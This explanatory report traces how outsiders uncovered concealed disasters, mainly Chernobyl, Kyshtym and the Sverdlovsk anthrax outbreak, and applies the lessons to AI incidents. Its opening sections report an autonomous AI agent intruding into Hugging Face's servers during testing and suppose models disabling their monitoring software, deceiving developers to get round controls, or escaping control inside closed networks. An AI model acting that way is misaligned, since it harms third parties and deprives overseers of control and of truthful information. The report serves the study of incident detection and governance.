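# How outsiders detect concealed disasters, and what this means for AI incidents

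## What it means to detect a disaster from outside

A harmful or dangerous event is concealed when the responsible state or company knows about it and does not disclose it. Outside detection means that someone the responsible party does not control discovers the event, or that an insider discloses it without permission. Governments have concealed reactor accidents, epidemics and weapons accidents, and foreign laboratories, doctors, émigrés and satellite analysts have often discovered them. In 2026, outsiders also discovered AI accidents that a company, rather than a government, had not disclosed.

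A state that stays silent about an event others may reveal mostly gains time, though occasionally it keeps the secret for good. The costs it puts off can be large. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) write in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* that a government that reports a disease outbreak may receive medical help from abroad, but its trading partners may restrict travel and trade. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS epidemic of 2003, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, which also cites an estimate that the epidemic cost the world economy $40 billion. Local officials make the same calculation. A field epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* recalled a cholera outbreak in a tourist town whose authorities did not want to declare it.

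If a concealed disaster is exposed, these consequences still follow, only later, and neighbours are also angry about losing days in which they could have isolated patients or closed a water intake. Whether concealment is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely exposure is and how soon it comes, which a simple decision model can express.

### From event to acknowledgment

Suppose a tank at a chemical plant leaks solvent into a river on a Monday night. Forty kilometres downstream, across a border, an automatic monitor at a waterworks registers a spike. That reading is a signal, meaning an observation that suggests something has happened, made before anyone knows the cause. Chemists at the waterworks use the speed of the current to estimate when and where the solvent entered the water, and find that only one plant on that stretch uses it, which gives them an attribution. On Thursday the waterworks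 publishes its readings, newspapers in both countries report them, and people come to believe that the plant leaked. The following Tuesday the upstream government confirms "a minor discharge". This is a partial acknowledgment, because it omits the quantity. The acknowledgment gap, counted from publication, is five days.

The chain from event to signal, attribution, public belief and acknowledgment can break at any link. A flooded river may dilute the solvent below what the monitor can measure, leaving no signal. The monitor may also record a spike that nobody looks at. If two plants use the same solvent, or a barge was passing, the chemists may blame the wrong party, which is misattribution. If a dirty sensor caused the spike and there was no leak, it is a false alarm.

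Attribution does not always lead to public belief, because governments that know of a disaster often don't disclose it. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, a study of how international organisations handle sensitive information, Carnegie and Carson find that states often withhold what they know about violations of international rules because disclosure could reveal how their intelligence services learned of them. The downstream government in the example might keep quiet for a more ordinary reason, such as a trade negotiation. If it does speak, the upstream government can present clean water samples of its own and leave the public unsure whom to believe.

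Acknowledgment is the step that outsiders can influence least. Good evidence makes it embarrassing for a government to deny a disaster, but the government can keep denying it for decades.

The links also do not always come in this order. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whose system it was. Attribution and acknowledgment came together five days later, when OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, connected the intrusion to its own testing of models.

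### Five kinds of detector

An instrument that measures a physical trace, such as a radiation filter or a seismometer, can detect a disaster only once the trace reaches it. Its operators must also know the normal background well enough to recognise a departure from it. To find the source, they need weather records or readings from other stations to compare. They do not need the responsible state's cooperation, which is why the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden could detect fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 before the Soviet Union had announced an accident.

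Networks that collect reports and rumours need someone on the spot who notices a problem and is willing to talk, and an organisation that is allowed to use what they say. For decades, the treaty rules of 1969 limited the World Health Organization (WHO) to information from governments, as Baker and Fidler (2006) explain in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. The rules adopted in 2005 let it use non-governmental sources too, and oblige a state to respond within 24 hours when the WHO asks it to verify a report. Rumours are often false, so verification is central to the method, although Laxminarayan and Malani point out that informal reports can also correct a false alarm.

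AI has rough counterparts to these networks. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) searches the news for reports of harm. Voluntary initiatives do most of this work, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses. The databases therefore depend heavily on people noticing harm and complaining about it.

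To detect a disaster by satellite, observers need a change that shows on the surface, a satellite overhead at the right time and an earlier image for comparison. They must also know where to look. Clouds block ordinary cameras but not radar. Satellites are much better at detecting craters, fires and new buildings than germs or software. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have states check on one another with "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, including to find undeclared data centres. A photograph can show that a data centre exists, but not what its computers are running.

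Victims can detect an intrusion from their own computer logs only if they kept logs and looked at them. Hugging Face noticed its intruder because software built on language models was sorting the company's security telemetry, the records its systems make automatically. Its staff then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Automatic alarms still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Logs also reveal more about what an intruder did than about who sent it, because an attacker can work through rented or stolen machines.

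Only insiders can detect a disaster when no trace of it leaves the site. They need first-hand knowledge, preferably backed by documents, someone to report to who will act, and some assurance that they will not lose their job or their liberty. The draft treaty calls individuals with evidence a key source of information and would give them protection and incentives. Existing law is patchier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the new American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and finds that California's law includes whistleblower protection for certain employees but New York's includes none.

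### Why some events are easier to find than others

How easily outsiders can detect a disaster depends little on how severe it is. Fallout drifts with the wind and a virus travels inside its hosts, so either can cross a border even if a government suppresses the news. Laxminarayan and Malani recount how one infected man from Guangdong spent a night in a Hong Kong hotel in February 2003 and infected at least 16 people, including travellers from Toronto and Singapore. A laboratory a thousand kilometres away can detect traces of a radioactive substance too small to harm anyone. An AI system that escapes its developer's control inside a closed network may be far more dangerous, yet send nothing outside that network.

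Kwon and Casper distinguish between AI systems that a company releases and those it uses only internally. Users complain about a released system, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. None of this happens with an internal system, so information about it reaches outsiders only if the company chooses to release it. They contrast this with nuclear power stations in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and have access to monitoring data.

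*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines what open-source intelligence, meaning inference from material anyone can lawfully obtain, could reveal about AI systems operating outside human control. Drawing on the literature and 14 interviews with specialists, it lists 12 observable traces, including conversations that users post online, leaked access keys and unexpected connections between servers. The paper concludes that such monitoring is worth building, but only as a complement to other methods. Many of the most informative records, such as a model's own telemetry, belong to companies. Outsiders can also see less when an AI agent moves from a cloud service to a mixture of cloud and local machines, and less still when it runs entirely on its owner's hardware. The methods were untested when the paper appeared in June 2026, because Bollinger and colleagues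 knew of no confirmed case to try them on.

A closed system can hide an event from its owner as well as from outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that, without thorough testing beforehand, companies will tend to discover faults in their internal systems only after something has failed. A developer that has not yet noticed an accident may be negligent, but it is not concealing the accident. If outsiders have only the developer's silence to go on, they usually cannot tell whether it is concealing an accident or has not noticed one.

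### What counts as an AI incident

Official definitions disagree about whether anything bad has to have happened. The OECD, as *Name it to tame it* explains, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or damage to property, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". The European Union's AI Act likewise ties its "serious incident" to harm that has occurred. For the study of concealment this line falls in an awkward place, because a developer may have as much reason to hide a narrow escape as an injury. An AI incident, in the sense used here, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or creates a serious danger, or in which its developer loses control over who holds a copy of it. It comes in three types:

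- An AI agent acts on outside systems. The agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions with little human direction, enters or disturbs computers that belong to someone else.
- Someone steals or leaks a model. What leaves is the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, which allow whoever has them to run it.
- A dangerous event stays inside the developer's systems. A model might, for example, disable the software that monitors it, without touching anything beyond the company's network.

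Incidents in which an AI agent acts on outside systems are the easiest to detect from outside, because the victim has logs. Model theft is harder to detect, because copying a file leaves the original in place. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists it among the incidents with no clear means of detection or attribution. Outsiders may have to rely on the company that was robbed, and what that company knows can change. Fireworks AI, an American company that holds models and data for its customers, said after a break-in in October 2026 that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. A second break-in followed later that month. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reported that on 10 November the company confirmed that intruders had reached incomplete model weights. A dangerous event that stays inside a company may leave no outside evidence unless an employee speaks about it.

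The incidents that developers must report by law are not always the ones outsiders can most easily see. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Under the Act's definition, reproduced by Sidhu and colleagues, theft of weights and loss of control qualify under their own headings only if they cause death or bodily injury. But a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls can qualify without hurting anyone, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can hardly ever see such deception, so the state depends on the developer's honesty to learn of it. Outsiders did see the Hugging Face intrusion, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first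 rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that a California official told a hearing it "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the breach had triggered a duty to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

### Silence by companies and silence by states

Companies can often legally say nothing about an AI incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on duties to report serious incidents in those jurisdictions. Of these, 78 record that no such provision exists, and only three provisions set both a deadline and a penalty. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) names the fear of exposing intellectual property as a cause of under-reporting. But companies are subject to a government. Courts can order them to hand over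 documents, victims can sue them, and they have no police force to stop newspapers or former employees from revealing an incident.

A state is well placed to conceal an accident because it can classify the evidence, prosecute people who disclose it and, in many countries, instruct the press. No higher authority can search its premises without its consent. Outsiders must therefore rely mainly on satellite photographs and on what crosses the border, such as particles, patients or émigrés.

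The two kinds of silence can also combine, when a company reports an incident to a government that does not pass the news on. In California, the public cannot obtain developers' incident reports through records requests. The reports may go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). The law also exempts reports from employees and assessments of the risks of internal use (Counsel Stack). Large developers must send the state summaries of these assessments, by default every three months. Annual public accounts of the incidents are not due until January 2027. Here the government is lawfully keeping a company's accident confidential. This becomes concealment by a state when the government runs the system itself, for instance in a military laboratory, or orders the company to keep quiet.

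An official refusal to comment proves little on its own. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face intrusion, even though OpenAI had already spoken about it publicly. By early December 2026, no AI incident concealed by a state had come to light. Perhaps none had happened, or perhaps one had happened inside a closed system where no outsider could notice it. A government that suspected such an accident in a neighbouring country would have no obvious body to ask. Just Security, writing about sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, observed that there are no diplomatic channels for a rapid joint response to AI harms, except where the harm fits an older category such as cybercrime. For a suspected outbreak, the same government could go to the WHO, which can ask the neighbour for verification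 and expect a response within a day.

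## Chernobyl, 1986: Swedish instruments find the fallout

In April 1986, a government that suspected a nuclear accident in a neighbouring country was in much the same position, because no general treaty obliged the neighbour to report it. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 01:23 local time on Saturday 26 April. The Soviet Union had announced nothing when Swedish engineers discovered the fallout on Monday, and the engineers at first thought it came from one of their own power stations.

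### The morning at Forsmark

The radioactive cloud reached the Baltic islands of Gotland and Öland at about six on Sunday morning. Strålskyddsnytt's *Tjernobyl 20 år* (2006), an anniversary issue of the Swedish radiation protection institute's magazine, describes how the pen of a recorder on the southern tip of Öland began to climb, followed by others at Eksjö, Erken and Solna. Nobody was reading the recorders. A Finnish station recorded raised radiation on Sunday evening, but the authority in Helsinki didn't receive the figures until the next morning.

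Just after seven on Monday 28 April, Clifford Robinson, a chemist at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm, set off a radiation monitor on his way out of a changing room. The radioactivity was on his shoes, which had never been inside the plant's controlled area. A faulty monitor seemed the most likely explanation until a second one sounded. Monitors at the neighbouring reactor were also sounding. Staff searched the buildings and found nothing unusual, but the ground outside was radioactive.

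Forsmark's managers suspected a leak at their own plant, and one of their reactors already had damaged fuel. They raised the alert level at 09:30. The news reached the National Institute of Radiation Protection (SSI) at around 10:00, and it convened its emergency group half an hour later, according to SSI's *Chernobyl* (1986). The local radio station reported a suspected leak at 10:30 and asked listeners to stay indoors. At 11:00, loudspeakers told everyone not needed to run the plant to leave, and by noon about 800 people had gathered at a decontamination station in a nearby village. Karl-Erik Sandstedt, who was in charge at Forsmark, said on the radio that there had probably been a release, "otherwise we cannot explain this radioactivity", the Kyiv Post reported in 2026.

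Because of the mistake, the operators prepared to shut down one reactor at two hours' notice, according to a log published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. They ordered oil-fired power stations to start up in its place and planned to cut electricity exports to Norway by 500 megawatts.

Measurements elsewhere soon made a local leak implausible. Studsvik, a nuclear research centre about 200 kilometres down the coast, also had abnormal readings. When Lars Wahlström, Forsmark's radiology supervisor, phoned, its managers were in a crisis meeting, convinced that one of their own laboratories was leaking. Finland and Denmark then confirmed raised levels, and Sweden's other three nuclear power plants did the same during the afternoon. Meanwhile, Wahlström's staff had checked even the inside of Forsmark's chimney. At 14:30 the evacuees could go home, some in plastic overshoes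 because their own shoes were too radioactive to keep.

### From fallout to a Soviet reactor

The attribution depended on a filter that was already in a laboratory in Stockholm. The National Defence Research Institute (FOA) drew air through filters at several places in Sweden to look for traces of nuclear tests. Ingemar Vintersved had collected the Stockholm filter that morning and left it on the bench, because natural radon products interfere with measurements until they have decayed for a few hours. When he heard the news from Forsmark on the radio, he put the filter in a gamma spectrometer, which identifies radioactive isotopes by the energies of their gamma rays. Within about a minute, it showed more fission products than he had ever seen.

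Bombs and reactors both split uranium or plutonium and leave many of the same fragments. To tell which had produced the fallout, FOA looked for caesium-134. Fission produces hardly any of it directly. It forms when stable caesium-133, which builds up in reactor fuel, absorbs a neutron. Fuel spends months or years among free neutrons in a reactor, so a good deal of caesium-134 accumulates, whereas a bomb explodes too quickly for this to happen. The filter contained caesium-134, and other isotope ratios also indicated a reactor. In later measurements on Swedish soil, the activity of caesium-134 was about 0.6 times that of caesium-137.

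Short-lived isotopes also gave the fallout's rough age, because they decay faster than the others and their share of the mixture falls with time. From samples taken at Forsmark, specialists estimated that the material had left a reactor between 10 and 48 hours earlier. The explosion had actually happened about 60 hours before, although the burning reactor was still releasing material.

FOA looked for the source of the fallout using "back trajectories", which the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute (SMHI) sent it every morning. A computer calculates these from recorded winds, working out step by step where the air over a given place was some hours earlier. That morning's trajectories for Stockholm ran back over Latvia or Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. No Swedish reactor lay on that path, but five Soviet nuclear sites were candidates: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh.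 FOA reported this to SSI at around 13:00, 45 minutes after it had heard about Forsmark.

A trajectory of this kind shows the path the air took, but not where along it the material entered. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout*, their account for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that suspicion first fell on Ignalina in Lithuania, which was much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl. By early afternoon, the Swedes had therefore identified the Soviet Union as the source, but not the power station.

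Christer Persson, a meteorologist at SMHI, had reached a similar answer on his own initiative with a research model. SSI's telephones were so busy that he had to fax it. He told the Kyiv Post that he became frightened when Moscow denied any accident, because he had not informed his superiors and thought he might have caused a political crisis.

Another possibility was that a satellite powered by a small reactor had burned up in the atmosphere. Partly to rule this out, Air Force jets with filters under their wings sampled the air over the Baltic at 300 metres and scanned higher altitudes up to 12 kilometres. That evening a helicopter crew found the cloud between 200 and 1,000 metres up, which was consistent with a source on the ground.

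Some of the measurements that day were misleading. Shortly after 17:00 a defence official on Gotland reported 150 microsieverts an hour, about a thousand times the normal level and perhaps enough to keep the islanders indoors. The smallest division on the military instrument was far above normal background, so the official could have misread it. FOA flew out better equipment and measured 0.2 microsieverts an hour, much as in Stockholm. The specialists then wrongly concluded from the jets' samples that the cloud had largely missed Gotland. A reconstruction in 1996 showed that the cloud's centre had probably been over the south of the island, beyond the end of the flight path.

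### Equipment built for bomb tests

Sweden could do all this within hours because it already had an air-sampling network, built for a different purpose. The network, run by FOA, had seven stations in April 1986 and gained an eighth that June. *Resuspensionsmätningar andra halvåret 1986* (Bjurman, Finck and colleagues, 1987) reports that fans at each station pulled about 1,100 cubic metres of air an hour through a glass-fibre filter. Staff changed the filters every two days or so and sent them to Stockholm for analysis. In routine use, the laboratory could detect caesium-137 at 0.2 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre, or about one decay per cubic metre every two months. After Chernobyl, iodine-131 on particles in Stockholm's air reached 11 becquerels per cubic metre, or 11 decays per cubic metre every second.

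This sensitivity mattered because the same laboratory could identify around 40 isotopes in the first filters, and because years of clean samples had shown what normal air contained. Far less sensitive instruments would have been enough to notice the fallout. FOA ran the network for the Foreign Ministry, which wanted to know whether other countries were complying with the test bans. The daily trajectories served the same purpose.

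SSI had a second network, of 25 stations that measured gamma radiation, which also dated from the era of atmospheric bomb tests but was in worse condition. Only three stations sent their data automatically. The others recorded readings with a pen on a paper disc that someone normally changed once a week, and on 28 April SSI had to phone the stations for readings. Gotland's station had been taken down during a move and never put back, because SSI was planning to close the network.

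The alarm came from a monitor for checking workers' shoes, not from the most sensitive equipment in the country, and it led people to suspect the wrong source. Vintersved would probably have measured his filter that afternoon anyway, so Sweden's detection of the fallout did not depend on Robinson's shoes alone.

### The Soviet denials and the statement

During the day a Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet bodies: the state committee for atomic energy, the ministry of electric power and the state committee for nuclear safety. According to *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, a New York Times report, Swedish officials said the Soviet authorities denied knowing of any problem until the evening. Some of those who answered may not have known about the accident, since the head of the KGB told the leadership that day that only a small circle knew. But the ministry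 of electric power had reported it to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 26 April.

At 21:00 in Moscow, 19:00 in Sweden, a newsreader on Soviet television read a short statement from the official news agency. An accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, people were receiving help, and the government had set up an inquiry. The statement did not mention when the accident had happened, that radioactive material had escaped, or that the authorities had evacuated everyone except essential workers from a city of 45,000.

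| Step | Swedish time | Moscow time |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Fri 25 April, 23:23 | Sat 26 April, 01:23 |
| Cloud reaches Gotland and Öland | Sun 27 April, about 06:00 | about 08:00 |
| Monitors sound at Forsmark | Mon 28 April, about 07:00 | about 09:00 |
| Local radio reports a suspected leak at Forsmark | 10:30 | 12:30 |
| FOA reports a reactor accident, probably Soviet | about 13:00 | about 15:00 |
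| Soviet statement | about 19:00 | about 21:00 |

The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident almost 68 hours after it happened. The acknowledgment gap was about eight and a half hours, counted from the first radio report, which still named Forsmark as the source.

The Soviet statement was a very partial acknowledgment. The next morning Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, told the Politburo that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed" (Vorotnikov, 1986, *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*). That day Soviet officials refused to give the Swedish ambassador any further information. But the Otago Daily Times reported that the Soviet embassy in Stockholm asked Sweden's nuclear inspectorate how to deal with burning graphite in a reactor core, which revealed more than the statement had. With so little official information, Western newspapers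 printed an unconfirmed report of 2,000 deaths.

Soviet officials disclosed more over the following weeks. By 1 May the government had admitted 197 injuries, and a few days later it invited Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, to Moscow, even as Radio Moscow called the damage to the reactor "insignificant". Later in May officials conceded that the reactor had exploded during a test. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl* put the reported number of people in hospital at about 300. The secret minutes for 12 May, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), record 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. The public figure was close to the number with symptoms but left out thousands of others in hospital.

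Soviet experts gave the IAEA a detailed technical account in Vienna in August that mainly blamed the operators, although the Politburo had known since July that the reactor's design was also at fault. The Politburo's minutes became public only after the journalist and deputy Alla Yaroshinskaya copied them in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up.

### Did Sweden force the admission?

Popular accounts often credit Sweden for the Soviet admission. Energia.gr's *How Sweden alerted the world about the danger of the Chernobyl disaster*, for example, gives Forsmark "a crucial role in forcing Soviet authorities to open up". This is plausible, since Moscow denied an accident when the Swedes asked, then issued its statement within hours.

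The Politburo decided that day to publish an announcement, but nobody mentions Sweden in the working record of the meeting, which the National Security Archive has translated as *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986*. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, says that they should issue a statement quickly, and several members agree. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, adds that the Americans will notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, reports that the cloud had reached Vilnius, on the way to the Baltic, the day before.

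The record does not include the time of the Politburo meeting, so it is unclear whether members knew about the Swedish inquiries when they decided to make an announcement. Dolgikh's radiation figures were from 9 a.m. Moscow time, when the first monitors were sounding at Forsmark. If the Politburo met before noon, it decided on an announcement before the Swedes knew where the fallout came from. If it met in the late afternoon, members could have known about the embassy's calls, though it would be odd for nobody to mention them.

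The leaders were also hiding the full disaster for only part of the two and a half days, because at first they didn't know about it. According to the first official report they received, on 26 April, the fire was out and no one needed to be evacuated. Over the weekend they learned how bad it was. By Monday they had moved tens of thousands of people but had still announced nothing.

The record supports the claim that Soviet leaders expected foreigners to find out, and that this was one argument for speaking first. It does not support the stronger claim that Swedish inquiries forced them to decide on a statement. Gorbachev gave another argument for speaking, that they should inform their own public before their allies. The inquiries may still have affected the timing, because the decision set no deadline and officials went on denying the accident for hours. Openness was not the usual Soviet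 practice. The government kept silent for decades about the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym, whose fallout stayed largely inside the country.

### The Early Notification Convention

Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, including Russia, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the text.

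A state must give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty covers listed facilities and activities, including any reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites and transport. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must promptly add what it knows about the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather and its own measurements, and keep this up to date. Every party must have a contact point available at all times, so a Swedish diplomat would no longer need to call three Soviet agencies.

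The treaty would have required a warning about Chernobyl well before Monday evening. It covers any release that "may" cross a border, so the duty to warn would have applied before the Soviet leaders were sure the cloud had left the country. But that duty would have depended on what they believed, and on 26 April they believed the fire was out.

The responsible state also decides whether an accident meets the test. The treaty sets no radiation threshold for "significance" and no limit in hours for "forthwith", whereas states must now answer the WHO about a suspected outbreak within 24 hours. The duty to notify doesn't cover accidents whose effects stay within the state's borders, or accidents with nuclear weapons, which are not on the treaty's list. For these, Article 3 provides only that states "may notify". The IAEA passes on the information it receives, but the treaty gives it no power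 to inspect a site where it suspects an unreported accident, and sets no penalty for failing to report. A state can also opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins.

One little-noticed article covers the case where no warning comes. If a country without nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that has not joined, the IAEA must, on request, study how to set up a suitable radiation monitoring system there. Sweden improved its own monitoring system. SSI's *Tio år efter kärnkraftolyckan i Tjernobyl* reports that by 1996 the country had 37 gamma stations that sent readings continuously and sounded an alarm when radiation rose too high.

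## Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and Henan: exposure by scientists and émigrés

The explosion near Kyshtym in September 1957 left a radioactive trail about 105 kilometres long in the southern Urals, far from any foreign air filter. Outsiders learned of it from travellers and exiles, and from scientists who had never been there. People, rather than instruments, also exposed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and the HIV epidemic among blood sellers in the Chinese province of Henan in the 1990s. Governments found these people's accounts easier to contradict than radiation readings.

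### Kyshtym: a disaster inferred from ecology papers

According to *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), a Copenhagen newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident" in April 1958 and linked it to Soviet weapons tests. The next year, an Austrian paper described an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. A 1962 review of nuclear incidents still listed it as an unconfirmed report about a reactor.

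The story reached a wide public through Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London. Medvedev (1976) mentioned the accident in *Two decades of dissidence*, published in New Scientist on 4 November, mainly to explain why Soviet physicists had fallen out with their government. He gave the wrong town and year, writing that nuclear waste buried near Blagoveshensk had overheated in 1958 and erupted "like a violent volcano". By his account, strong winds had carried the dust hundreds of miles, and officials had evacuated many villages only after people showed symptoms of radiation sickness. He thought that hundreds had died.

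A few days later a reporter asked Sir John Hill, the chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, about the story. Hill called it "a figment of the imagination", and newspapers in Britain and abroad quoted him, as Patterson (1979) recounts in a review of Medvedev's later book on the disaster.

Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel in 1972, then wrote to the Jerusalem Post about a drive he had made between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in 1960. About 100 kilometres from Sverdlovsk, he passed a sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres and to go as fast as they could. He saw no villages, fields or herds on either side, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. In a later letter to Soran and Stillman, he separated what he had seen, which showed only that the land was empty and off limits, from what local people had told him about the cause.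 They said that a military nuclear plant near Kyshtym had exploded, but none of them knew what kind of explosion it was.

Meanwhile, Medvedev set out to prove his case from published Soviet research. In 1958 a former professor had invited him to join a secret institute that would study the contaminated region. He refused because the censors would not have let him publish, but he knew which colleagues had accepted. Patterson describes how their names disappeared from the journals and reappeared in the late 1960s, when censorship eased, on papers about how radioactive substances move through lakes, soil, plants and animals. The scientists called the contamination experimental and did not say where it was.

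Medvedev first argued that nobody could have contaminated these places on purpose. Soviet scientists had reported strontium-90 in lakes and over areas of land far larger than any responsible scientist would pollute for an experiment. In one case the radiation had killed entire stands of mature trees, and the damage was worse on the windward side of the forest, as if the material had blown in. He then used the plants and animals named in the papers to trace the collection sites to Chelyabinsk province. Soviet scientists had presented some of this research at a Geneva conference in 1971, but nobody asked a question about it at the session, which Sir John Hill chaired.

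Many American nuclear scientists remained unconvinced, mostly because they did not believe stored waste could explode. In a 1979 paper in Science, quoted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), Stratton and colleagues called a steam explosion in a waste tank "most improbable". But that December, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee published *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), based on their search of more than 150 Soviet papers. They concluded, as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*, that a large airborne release had occurred within 50 kilometres of Kasli, a town near Kyshtym, in the winter of 1957–58. At least 25 to 100 square kilometres were highly contaminated. They thought the most likely cause was a chemical explosion in waste from plutonium production, which could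 happen without a nuclear explosion.

Soran and Stillman, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, agreed that the land was contaminated but blamed years of careless practice. They assumed that the Soviet plant resembled Hanford, the American plutonium works, which returned its used cooling water to the Columbia River. The Columbia carries about 3,400 cubic metres a second, but the Techa, below the Soviet plant, carries about three, so water from leaky reactors could have poisoned its valley without any accident. They suggested that acid fumes from the chemical works could have killed the vegetation, and that officials might have burned the farmhouses after moving the inhabitants out, which would explain the chimneys Tumerman saw. To explain the airborne contamination, however, they had to suggest either that wind had scattered dust from a dried-up waste pond or that chemicals in the pond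 had exploded, which conceded much of what they were disputing.

On 16 June 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that a tank of waste had exploded at a military plant near Kasli. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported that Boris Nikipelov, a deputy minister, called it a chemical explosion. Tass, the official news agency, said the explosion had released 2 million curies, compared with 50 million at Chernobyl, and that more than 10,000 people had been evacuated. It also said there had been no casualties. Medvedev had been right about the region and the exploding waste, but the admission did not support his claim that hundreds had died.

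### Sverdlovsk: mapping the dead against the wind

In October 1979 Posev, an anti-Soviet émigré magazine in Frankfurt, reported that a germ accident had killed thousands of people in Novosibirsk. The British magazine Now! turned this into a cover story. The following January, Posev reported in a more detailed article that an explosion at a military settlement near Sverdlovsk, 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, had released anthrax, and that 30 to 40 people had died each day for a month. The magazine did not explain until April that its Novosibirsk story had been about Sverdlovsk. Medvedev (1980) traced this history in *Russian germ war fiasco* and concluded that nobody had yet produced evidence of a weapons accident.

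American analysts had missed the outbreak. According to the National Security Archive, the émigré reports led them to re-examine satellite images and intercepted communications from spring 1979, and they found possible corroboration. On 18 March 1980, a State Department spokesman said publicly that the outbreak raised questions about Soviet compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons.

Moscow replied that there had been an anthrax outbreak but falsely blamed infected livestock and uninspected meat. The explanation was plausible because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917. Sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that spring, and officials had put up posters about tainted meat and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints.

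Medvedev also doubted on medical grounds that a cloud of spores was responsible. He believed that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within hours and die within days, so a single release could not cause an epidemic lasting a month. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three of his later co-authors heard them. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall thinking that the doctors' case was plausible but needed more evidence from autopsies and the pattern of infections.

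They were able to look for it themselves in June 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Local doctors told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate their families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their relatives, to find out where each patient had been in the days before falling ill.

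The investigators knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, and marked where each had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a strip about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine patients lived in the strip.

Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere helped to fix the date. They were reservists whose classes at an army base beside Compound 19 began on the morning of Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport show that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and it seldom did so during the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

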